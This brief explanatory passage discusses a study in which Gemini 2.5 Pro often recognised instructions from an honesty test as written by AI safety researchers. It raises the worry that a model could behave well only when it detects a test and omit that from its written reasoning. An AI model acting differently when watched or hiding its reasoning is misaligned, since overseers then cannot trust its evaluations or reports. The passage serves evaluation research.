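The weakness of this approach is that the model may recognize the test. Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of the person who wrote each of several sets of instructions. It very often guessed AI safety researcher or AI engineer for instructions from a well-known honesty test, but rarely for instructions from real users. A model that can tell the difference might behave well only when it detects a test. Its written reasoning would sometimes reveal this, but models don't always write down what determines their answers, and a more capable model might learn to leave it out.
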